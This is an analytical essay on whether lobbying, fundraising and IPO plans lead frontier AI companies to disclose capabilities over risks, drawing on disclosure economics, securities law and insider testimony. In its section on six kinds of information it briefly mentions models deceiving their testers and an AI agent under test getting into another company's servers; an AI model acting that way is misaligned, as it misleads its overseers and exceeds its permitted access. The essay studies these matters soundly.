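# Do lobbying, fundraising and IPO plans bias what frontier AI companies disclose toward capabilities?

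## What AI companies disclose, to whom, and what they stand to gain

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company trains its models, runs the first tests on them and watches how customers use them, so it knows things that outsiders cannot learn until it discloses them. The law requires some disclosures, but most are voluntary, so the company decides what to publish, when, and in what words.

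The same companies are raising record sums, selling shares to the public or preparing to, and lobbying the lawmakers who would regulate them. Critics suspect that these interests tilt disclosure towards what the models can do and away from risks, failures and costs. This suspicion involves three claims: that companies have a reason to tilt what they publish, that what they publish is in fact tilted, and that the reason explains the tilt. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a company might publish more about capabilities merely because capability tests are cheap to run and produce a score.

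### Where companies speak, and what a falsehood costs them

Companies usually announce a new model in a launch post, a web page that describes the model and lists its benchmark scores (results on standard tests). Customers, software developers and journalists read it. No outside check is required before publication, though anyone with access to the model can rerun the public benchmarks afterwards. A false claim first damages the company's reputation. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive advertising, but for a first offence it usually obtains an order to stop, not a fine.

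Alongside the post, most developers publish a system card, also called a model card, which reports tests of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Its readers are researchers, officials, large customers and the technical press. Most of the results are first-party evaluations, meaning the developer's own tests. Some developers also invite outsiders to run third-party evaluations, but the developer grants access, so it has a large say in which version the outsiders see and for how long. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in system cards, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

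Research papers go to other researchers, who are best able to spot errors, and the penalty for a bad paper is professional embarrassment. But companies post many of their papers without peer review, and outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model the company has not released.

Executives' essays and interviews reach far more people, including lawmakers and investors, and face the least checking. They consist largely of forecasts and promises, which are hard to prove false. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over the safety of new systems and not to bend to business or political pressure, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduced. Outsiders would be unable to tell when the company had broken that promise.

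Testimony to legislators has formal safeguards. Committee members and their staff can question witnesses, and lying under oath to a congressional committee is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. But most contact with lawmakers takes place in private meetings. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports of what they spent and which bills they discussed. Journalists and watchdog groups read these reports, and the Government Accountability Office audits a sample. The reports do not have to include what the lobbyists argued.

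Companies also show documents to private investors, who have usually promised confidentiality and do their own checks before they invest. The federal ban on securities fraud covers private sales too, but a buyer who sues must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. The public sees these documents only when someone passes them on, as happened with OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relayed revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

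A company that wants to sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For most American companies this is Form S-1. Its risk factors section lists what could harm the business and its investors. Fund managers and their lawyers read this section most closely, but small investors have reason to read it too. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for them.

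The S-1 gets more checking than any other channel. Auditors examine the accounts, and SEC staff who review the drafts may ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The main deterrent to misleading investors is the risk of a lawsuit. Buyers can sue over a false statement or omission that would matter to a reasonable investor, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they took care.

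Securities law also restricts what a company may say elsewhere around an offering, during the "quiet period". In June, Anthropic (2026) announced in a notice of a few sentences that it had submitted a confidential draft. The company said it had not yet set a price or a number of shares and was not offering anything for sale.

The penalty for a false statement therefore varies greatly with where a company makes it. But companies face much less liability for choosing which true statements to make than for making false ones. Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported. Investors could sue if the number were wrong, but they would have a much weaker case if it were right and Anthropic had chosen a flattering unit. An S-1 must contain what matters to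 investors, so it has to cover a danger to people who own no shares only to the extent that the danger could hurt the company.

### Six kinds of information

Six kinds of information move through these channels. The first is capability claims, like the one about Claude's code. Dangerous-capability results are findings that a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network without human help. Reports of misbehaviour describe conduct that nobody asked for, such as a model deceiving its testers. Reports on safeguards describe the protections around a model, for instance by giving the share of requests for weapon-making instructions that its filters stop. Incidents are things that have already gone wrong outside the laboratory's plans, as when an AI agent under test gets into another company's servers. The last kind covers resources and social harms, including money, electricity,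 water and lost jobs. One example is Anthropic's commitment to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

Companies' disclosures can't be divided into capabilities and safety and compared by volume, because dangerous-capability results belong to both categories. For example, a system card might report that a model can discover and exploit flaws in widely used software. The same sentence gives a security firm a reason to buy, while a regulator may see a reason to intervene and an investor may see both a larger market and a larger liability.

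Whether a company's disclosures seem to favour capabilities can depend on how dangerous-capability results are classified. Suppose a system card has 40 pages on ordinary benchmarks, 30 on cyberattack tests and 30 on misbehaviour and safeguards. The card is 70% about capabilities if the cyberattack pages count as capability information, but 60% about risks if they count as risk information. It could therefore be cited as evidence that companies boast or that they are candid. Any fair tally has to count dangerous-capability results separately or report the total both ways.

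### What would count as bias

Disclosure bias here means a consistent gap between what a company knows and what it publishes that favours one kind of information. It can occur without any false statements. A company can omit a result (selection), or publish everything but put the benchmark table at the top of the launch post and a failed safeguard test deep in the system card (emphasis). The other two forms, timing and framing, both came up when Anthropic filed its S-1.

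Anthropic left its third-quarter revenue blank in the filing of 26 October and supplied the figures a week later. Until then, the latest quarterly result investors had was a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. The new figures showed an operating loss of $567 million. The delay looks like timing bias, but National Law Review thought it plausible that the company had simply not finished its quarterly accounts. It also pointed out that a company that wanted to delay the news could have stopped at the June figures without printing conspicuous blanks.

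In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects) only briefly and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The filing does warn of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", which Kahawatungu quoted in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The complaint is therefore about framing, and how much weight a reader would give the warning is harder to settle than whether a number is missing.

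Single cases like these cannot show that bias is systematic. For that, the gap has to run in the same direction most of the time and appear at several companies, since one firm's habits may come from its lawyers. Evidence that fundraising causes the gap would have to show it growing when a company is raising money, shrinking when it is not, and being smaller at companies that need less outside money. Without that pattern, a lopsided record could equally come from the relative cost of tests, or from a decision to keep details of dangerous abilities away from people who would use them. Even a clear pattern would not be proof, because there are perhaps half a dozen companies to compare, and their models, staff and legal duties are all changing at the same time.

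A harder problem is that measuring bias requires knowing both what a company published and what it withheld, and outsiders usually see only what it published. Suppose a company runs 50 capability tests and 50 risk tests, and publishes 45 of the first and 20 of the second. It has published 90% of its capability results and 40% of its risk results, which is a large bias. Suppose another company runs 45 capability tests and 20 risk tests and publishes them all. It has withheld nothing, though one might fault it for testing too little. The two companies' system cards could be identical, so a reader couldn't tell from them which company had withheld results.

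This is the baseline problem, and it affects almost every study of what AI companies publish. Some sources of evidence partly address it. Leaks, lawsuits and former employees sometimes reveal what a company knew at a given date. Outside testers can find what the developer did not report, although that leaves open whether the developer had found it too. Securities law also provides a little evidence, because the confidential drafts of an S-1 become public along with the filing. National Law Review compares these drafts with final versions, but notes that a change may reflect a request from the SEC, a development in the business or a decision by management.

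### The stakes in late 2026

The incentive is much easier to document. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 a few days after its last private funding round. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought further shares in a private placement, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the share price fell to a low of $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to $122.18 on 3 December.

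Some valuations of Anthropic count only existing shares, while others also include employees' options and restricted shares. According to The Tech Portal, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price by the first method and about $1.5 trillion by the second. The $2 trillion in the headline of The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) is consistent with the second method at the first morning's peak share price.

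The co-founders' personal wealth depends heavily on the company's share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that each of the seven kept between 237 and 241 million shares after the offering. A one-dollar rise in the share price is therefore worth roughly $240 million to each of them. At $83 a share, the seven holdings total about $139 billion, somewhat below the "nearly $150 billion" that The Korea Times gave.

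Anthropic's employees also have a financial stake. Their options have an average exercise price of $2.91, and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. In April, Anthropic arranged a sale for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, at $25.91, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The people who test models and write system cards therefore have reason to care about the share price at particular times, whether or not it affects what they write.

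Anthropic's legal structure partly counters these financial incentives. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force the company to prioritize its share price. The structure does less to counter the founders' own financial incentives.

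OpenAI remains private, and it loses money fast enough to need investors often. In its latest round it raised half of what it had first sought, at a lower valuation than it had pitched, according to a CNBC report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already put off a listing in September, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) connected the delay to safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said he expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

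xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed in June; Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives its value then and since. That value covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. Google and Meta listed long ago and earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor guide to what their AI work is worth.

| Stake | Latest figure | Source |
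|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, last private round | $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, May 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic, listing (19 November 2026) | $93.5 billion from the IPO, plus $26 billion from the private placement | Nairametrics |
| Anthropic, market value | about $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026 | CNA |
| Anthropic, spending commitments, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months | The Tech Portal |
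| Anthropic, employee options | $119 billion in paper gains at 30 September 2026, about $73 billion of it vested | The Business Times |
| OpenAI, latest private round | $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, November 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| OpenAI, listing | 2027 at the earliest | Garfinkle |
| SpaceX with xAI, listing (June 2026) | $1.77 trillion at the offer price, about $1.95 trillion in late November | Gulf News |

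Spending commitments may matter more than valuations. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that rate it would take about thirteen years of sales to match what the company has promised to spend. It has to keep growing very quickly or keep raising money, and probably both, so it still needs the confidence of customers and investors after its IPO.

A company with this much at stake wants people to believe in it, but that doesn't settle which way its disclosures will lean. There are three views. The first is that customers and investors pay for what a model can do, so companies announce good scores at once and delay bad findings. The second is that companies advertise danger itself, because a frightening model seems powerful and alarm encourages rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes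 to serve the industry instead of the public. The third is that companies benefit from being candid about risk. Buyers and regulators take silence as a sign of worse news, so a company does better to publish even an unflattering result than to withhold it. Economists call this process unraveling. The three views differ on what system cards contain and on whether companies inflate their capability claims or hold capabilities back. They also imply different behaviour when a company is raising money, talking to lawmakers or dealing with an incident that nobody else has noticed. Finally, they differ on whether tobacco, drug and oil companies, whose internal files courts and investigators later opened, are a fair guide to what AI companies will do.

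## The view that commercial pressure favours news about capabilities

A high score on a coding test helps a company win customers and investors, while a finding that its model deceives testers may bring lawsuits, a delayed launch or new rules. People who think commercial pressure favours capability news believe this difference is enough to bias what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep AI companies from publicizing findings that could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators, and even from researching them thoroughly.

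The argument assumes only that companies choose which true results to publish, not that anyone lies. Economists have studied this choice since about 1980, and their earliest result was that a company making it cannot hide anything. Anyone arguing that disclosure is biased toward capabilities therefore has to start by explaining why that result fails.

### Why hiding bad results should fail

Suppose every developer runs the same test, all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and customers know that everyone has run it. If only developers with scores above 90 publish, customers will assume that a silent developer scored 45 on average, so a developer that scored 80 would benefit from publishing. But once everyone above 45 publishes, the average score among silent developers falls to about 22, so those with 30 or 40 would benefit too. This continues until only a developer that scored zero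 has nothing to gain by publishing. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this "unraveling" argument to Grossman and Hart in 1980 and to separate papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

In the general proof, readers value a silent company at the average of the results that companies withhold. Unless those results are all identical, at least one is better than the average, and the company that has it would gain by publishing it.

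For this to work, readers must know that the company has a result, publishing it must take no money or effort, and readers must draw the right conclusion if the company stays silent. These conditions hold fairly well for a famous benchmark, but much less well for a test of whether a model sabotages its users' work.

### When readers do not know which tests a company ran

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because outsiders cannot be sure the manager has the information. A company that has not run a test cannot prove that it hasn't, so a company that withholds a bad result can look like one that has no result.

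Smith sets out the general model in his Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In a simple case, a result's value lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company has the result with probability p. The company publishes the result if it has one with a value above a threshold t, and otherwise stays silent.

Silence can then mean either of two things. The company may have no result, which happens with probability 1 − p, and readers then expect the average value of 1/2. Or it may have a result below t and be hiding it, which happens with probability p × t, and such results average t/2. Readers weight the two possibilities by how likely they are:

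E[value | silence] = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A company whose result lies exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this expression has to equal t. Setting it equal to t and multiplying out gives

p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If p is 1, the threshold is zero and the company publishes everything, as in the unraveling argument. If p is less than 1, the company hides some results, and the share it hides is larger when readers think it is less likely to have any.

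| Chance that the company has the result | Share of its results that it hides | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | worst 9% | 90% |
| 90% | worst 24% | 68% |
| 50% | worst 41% | 29% |
| 10% | worst 49% | 5% |

The last column explains the pattern. When readers are almost certain that a company ran a test, most silences are concealment, and readers treat them that way. When readers are less certain, most silences mean that no test was run, so a company can withhold a bad result without readers inferring it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same effect in a more general setting. The hidden share never reaches half, because a company with an above-average result always does better by publishing it.

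Applied to AI, the model predicts that companies will disclose more about capabilities than about safety. Everyone assumes that a developer has run the best-known capability benchmarks, and outsiders can often run them anyway, so a missing score looks like a bad one. A missing safety test is harder to notice, because nobody has agreed on which tests a system card should contain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists internal evaluation results and safety problems found during development among the things that developers know and outsiders don't. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies had no standard methods for safety tests and rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. They also found that companies often reported results too vaguely to guide policy, which lets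 a company avoid both stating a bad result clearly and saying nothing.

Suppose a company runs 100 benchmarks and 100 safety tests. Readers think there is a 90% chance that it ran any given benchmark and a 50% chance that it ran any given safety test. If the company follows the same rule for both, it will publish 76 benchmark results and 59 safety results, even if nobody there decided to play down risk.

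But the readers in this example underestimate how much safety testing the company does. If their estimate were right, and the company had 90 benchmark results and 50 safety results, it would withhold 22 and 21 of them respectively. It would publish 68 benchmark results and 29 safety results, and almost all of that gap would come from safety tests it never ran. The company would still be biased, because it would withhold a larger share of its safety results, but readers would be badly wrong to attribute the whole gap to concealment.

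Commercial pressure could also explain why the company ran fewer safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest at companies that compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. It says this pressures safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to keep a launch on schedule. A test that is never run produces no result that could leak or that a court could order the company to hand over.

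*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that did not involve AI models. Four Meta employees alleged to Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some kinds of data about those children. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

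Dye's model also suggests a remedy, which is to tell readers that a result exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, describes an agreement under which the developer may block publication of the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. Readers would then know that findings existed, and silence about them would count against the company. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A developer might still agree to such terms in a private contract, but readers would have no way to know.

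### When publishing is costly or readers are trusting

Unraveling can also stop when everyone knows that the company has a result, if publishing it is costly, as Verrecchia argued in 1983. In Smith's version, the company publishes only if the result's value minus the cost c is greater than the value of silence, so the threshold T satisfies T − c = E[value | value below T]. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore leads the company to hide the worst 20% of its results.

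Companies risk very little by publishing benchmark scores, which also advertise their models. Publishing results about safeguards can be riskier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with models that developers use inside their own companies, warns that details of safeguards and of how developers stress-test them could expose security weaknesses. It adds that developers may be reluctant to publish results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. A company may therefore leave out these results to protect the public or to protect itself. Outsiders cannot tell which from the omission alone, and the company may not be entirely sure either.

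Verrecchia's model assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the result. This fits safety testing poorly, because a failed safeguard test is more embarrassing to publish than a passed one and more useful to an attacker. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) allows the cost to vary with the information. It also treats Dye's model as a special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite, so both explanations can apply at once.

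Smith notes that companies tend to publish good news that discourages competitors and withhold good news that would help rivals. For an AI company, a record score discourages competitors, while the training method behind it would help them. Commercial pressure should therefore produce many announcements of what a model can do but few explanations of how the company achieved it, which is a narrower bias than a general preference for capability information.

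The remaining explanation is that readers are not suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more for a high guess. Players revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas if unraveling worked, silence would always mean a 1. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected guessers to respond, and those expectations were right on average. Many guessers guessed too high when the other player stayed silent, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses.

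A company can benefit from silence even if only a few readers are trusting. Suppose a fraction n of readers learn nothing from silence and assume the average value of 1/2, while the rest draw the correct conclusion. If the company cares about the average opinion, it hides results below a threshold t that satisfies t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n/(1 + n). The company hides the worst 20% of its results if a quarter of readers are trusting, and the worst third if half are.

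Feedback probably also favours capability information. A customer who buys a model for its coding score finds out within days whether it can code, but even after reading the system card may never learn that the developer ran a test for deception and left it out. However, the players in the experiment were guessing numbers for small sums, while the readers of system cards include specialists who look for omissions as part of their job.

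### What insiders have said

These models describe what a self-interested company would do. Evidence about what AI companies have done comes largely from people who worked at them, and most of the best-known cases involve OpenAI.

In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and later told Piper about the terms.

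Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In the reply, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the provision should never have been in any of the company's documents and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He also said he had not known about the provision, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then published incorporation documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he knew about the exit terms. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement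 clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The clause could have kept former employees quiet even though OpenAI never enforced it. Former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders which tests a company ran, so silencing them keeps p in Dye's model low. But the terms do not show that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding.

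In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The letter is good evidence that insiders thought companies were not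 sharing important information, but it gives no examples, so readers cannot judge how important that information was.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and that about 16 of them remained. He said the departures were not a coordinated protest and that individuals were just giving up. A smaller team may produce fewer findings, but departures alone do not show whether the company published the findings it had.

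Other cases concern research that people wanted to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over a paper she had co-written that implicitly criticized the company. According to the New York Times, he thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and argued that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. This is unusually direct evidence that concern about a regulator shaped how an AI company's chief executive reacted to safety research. Still, the paper was already public and drew on published sources, not hidden test results.

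Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described the post as essentially his dream job but gave the limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere. His account suggests that a company can restrict publication a great deal through rules that its own researchers consider fair in principle.

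The most specific allegation came in 2025 and concerned research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites a WIRED report in which sources said his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. According to Gizmodo, the same report claimed that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least one other member of the team reportedly left for similar reasons.

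OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work that covers disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that, because it puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. OpenAI still studies AI's effects on jobs. It runs a programme for outside economists, and OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026) features one of its labour economists discussing how AI affects work. But Cunningham complained about which findings the company was willing to publish, and checking that would require a list of the team's draft papers and what happened to them.

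Two resignations in February 2026 were also about commercial pressure, though neither person accused their employer of hiding a result. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the New York Times that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, told colleagues he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organization, but he made no specific accusation against the company.

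Google's best-known case is older and involves Timnit Gebru. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the company fired her after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned, and its head of AI said the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. Motives are hard to establish in this kind of internal review, because a manager who dislikes a paper's conclusion can usually find a real fault in it.

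Researchers can also favour good news through ordinary technical choices, without anyone blocking a paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare several studies of Meta's social networks. One study of possible benefits to well-being counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for the number of comparisons. One of them estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the study reported no significant effect. The same result would have counted as significant under the well-being study's standard. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and different researchers worked on the two questions, but the result was a stricter standard for harms than for benefits. Companies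 could treat capability and safety tests in the same uneven way and still report every number accurately.

### How much the argument explains

The economics and the testimony both make it likely that AI companies have a motive to favour capability news and sometimes act on it, but neither shows how large the effect is. The 24% and 41% in the worked example come from probabilities chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured readers' estimates of the chance that a company ran a particular safety test.

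The amount of money at stake is not enough to work out how much a company hides. Smith shows that in Dye's model the chance of disclosure stays the same when results matter more, so a company would hide the same share of its results even if each one moved the share price ten times as much. In Verrecchia's model, higher stakes lead to less hiding if the cost of publishing stays fixed. With a publishing cost of 0.1, the company hides 20% of results when their values range from 0 to 1, but 10% when they range from 0 to 2. Both models assume a company without scruples, so they leave out the possibility that a large enough sum would overcome a company's scruples. A share sale might also attract more trusting readers or raise the legal cost of a mistake. These effects could increase or reduce hiding, and comparisons of companies before and after real offerings are a better guide to them than theory.

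A bias in what companies publish also need not mislead readers on average. In both models, readers know the company's disclosure rule and lower their estimates when it is silent, so their beliefs are right on average even though the published results look too good. Whether the public is misled therefore depends largely on how many readers are as trusting as the guessers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Readers can still be badly wrong about a particular company. For example, a reader who correctly gives a silent company a middling score will rate it far too highly if it is withholding a terrible result.

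Testimony also has a selection problem. People who leave a company angry have more reason to speak than people who leave content, so their accounts can exaggerate any bias in what the company discloses. Confidentiality agreements and unsold shares keep other people quiet, which can hide that bias. Developers who still work on model reports could add a lot by explaining in interviews why they left particular results out.

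Dye's model also predicts that companies will be candid about any test that readers expect. If every large developer's system card reports how well a model carries out cyberattacks, readers will be suspicious of a card that omits this section, so a company will publish even a fairly bad result. The bias should therefore appear within safety information too, with companies reporting on familiar dangers and saying little about tests outsiders have never heard of. Evidence that companies treated all risk information equally badly would count against this explanation.

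Managers also publish more bad news than these theories predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they wait. The models leave out both motives because they assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. An AI company that expects to need investors' money for years has reason to care about its long-term share price.

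## The view that AI companies advertise danger

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger rather than hide it, and make two separate charges. The marketing charge is that companies use danger to sell their models and shares, since a model that could break into banks must be very good with software. The capture charge is that companies use fear to bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

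### Danger as a sales message

The charge that AI companies use danger as marketing owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, a technology scholar who coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021, as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel was complaining less about companies than about critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its product but present the product as a menace instead of a miracle. Belshaw connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg has supposedly been selling to investors. Critics who warn that Meta's advertising can control minds are repeating that sales pitch.

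In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the charge to people inside the industry. They accept that some who sign public statements about human extinction are sincerely worried, but say that for others signing is "a running of the con" (quoted by Religion News Service). They also argue that AI's boosters and its doomers are alike in crediting the technology with enormous power. According to a review in Scroll.in, they think this talk draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, for example to the environment, and lets companies keep control of how the technology develops.

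If AI companies do advertise danger as marketing, that would be another bias toward capabilities. They would publicize dangers that suggest a model is powerful and say less about those that suggest it is poor, such as a safety filter that users can easily get around.

One reply is that the danger is real. *"The AI Con" Con* objects that Bender and Hanna describe AI roughly as it was in 2020. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the dangers are imaginary, but less of one for the claim that companies use danger as marketing, because a company can advertise a real danger.

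### Fear as a lobbying tool

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the capture charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman publicly sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

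In a podcast that May, Sacks said that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

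Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same for everyone. Suppose mandatory testing costs each developer $20 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than three hours, while a startup with annual sales of $10 million could not afford the tests. Exempting small developers removes this effect, and the main duties in California's act apply to large ones. But rules could still hurt rivals that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. Wilcox's opinion piece *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026), published after Anthropic's IPO, argued that the company fears these models most because it depends on keeping its own closed and expensive. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) instead alleges that the outside evaluators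 Amodei wants would have financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

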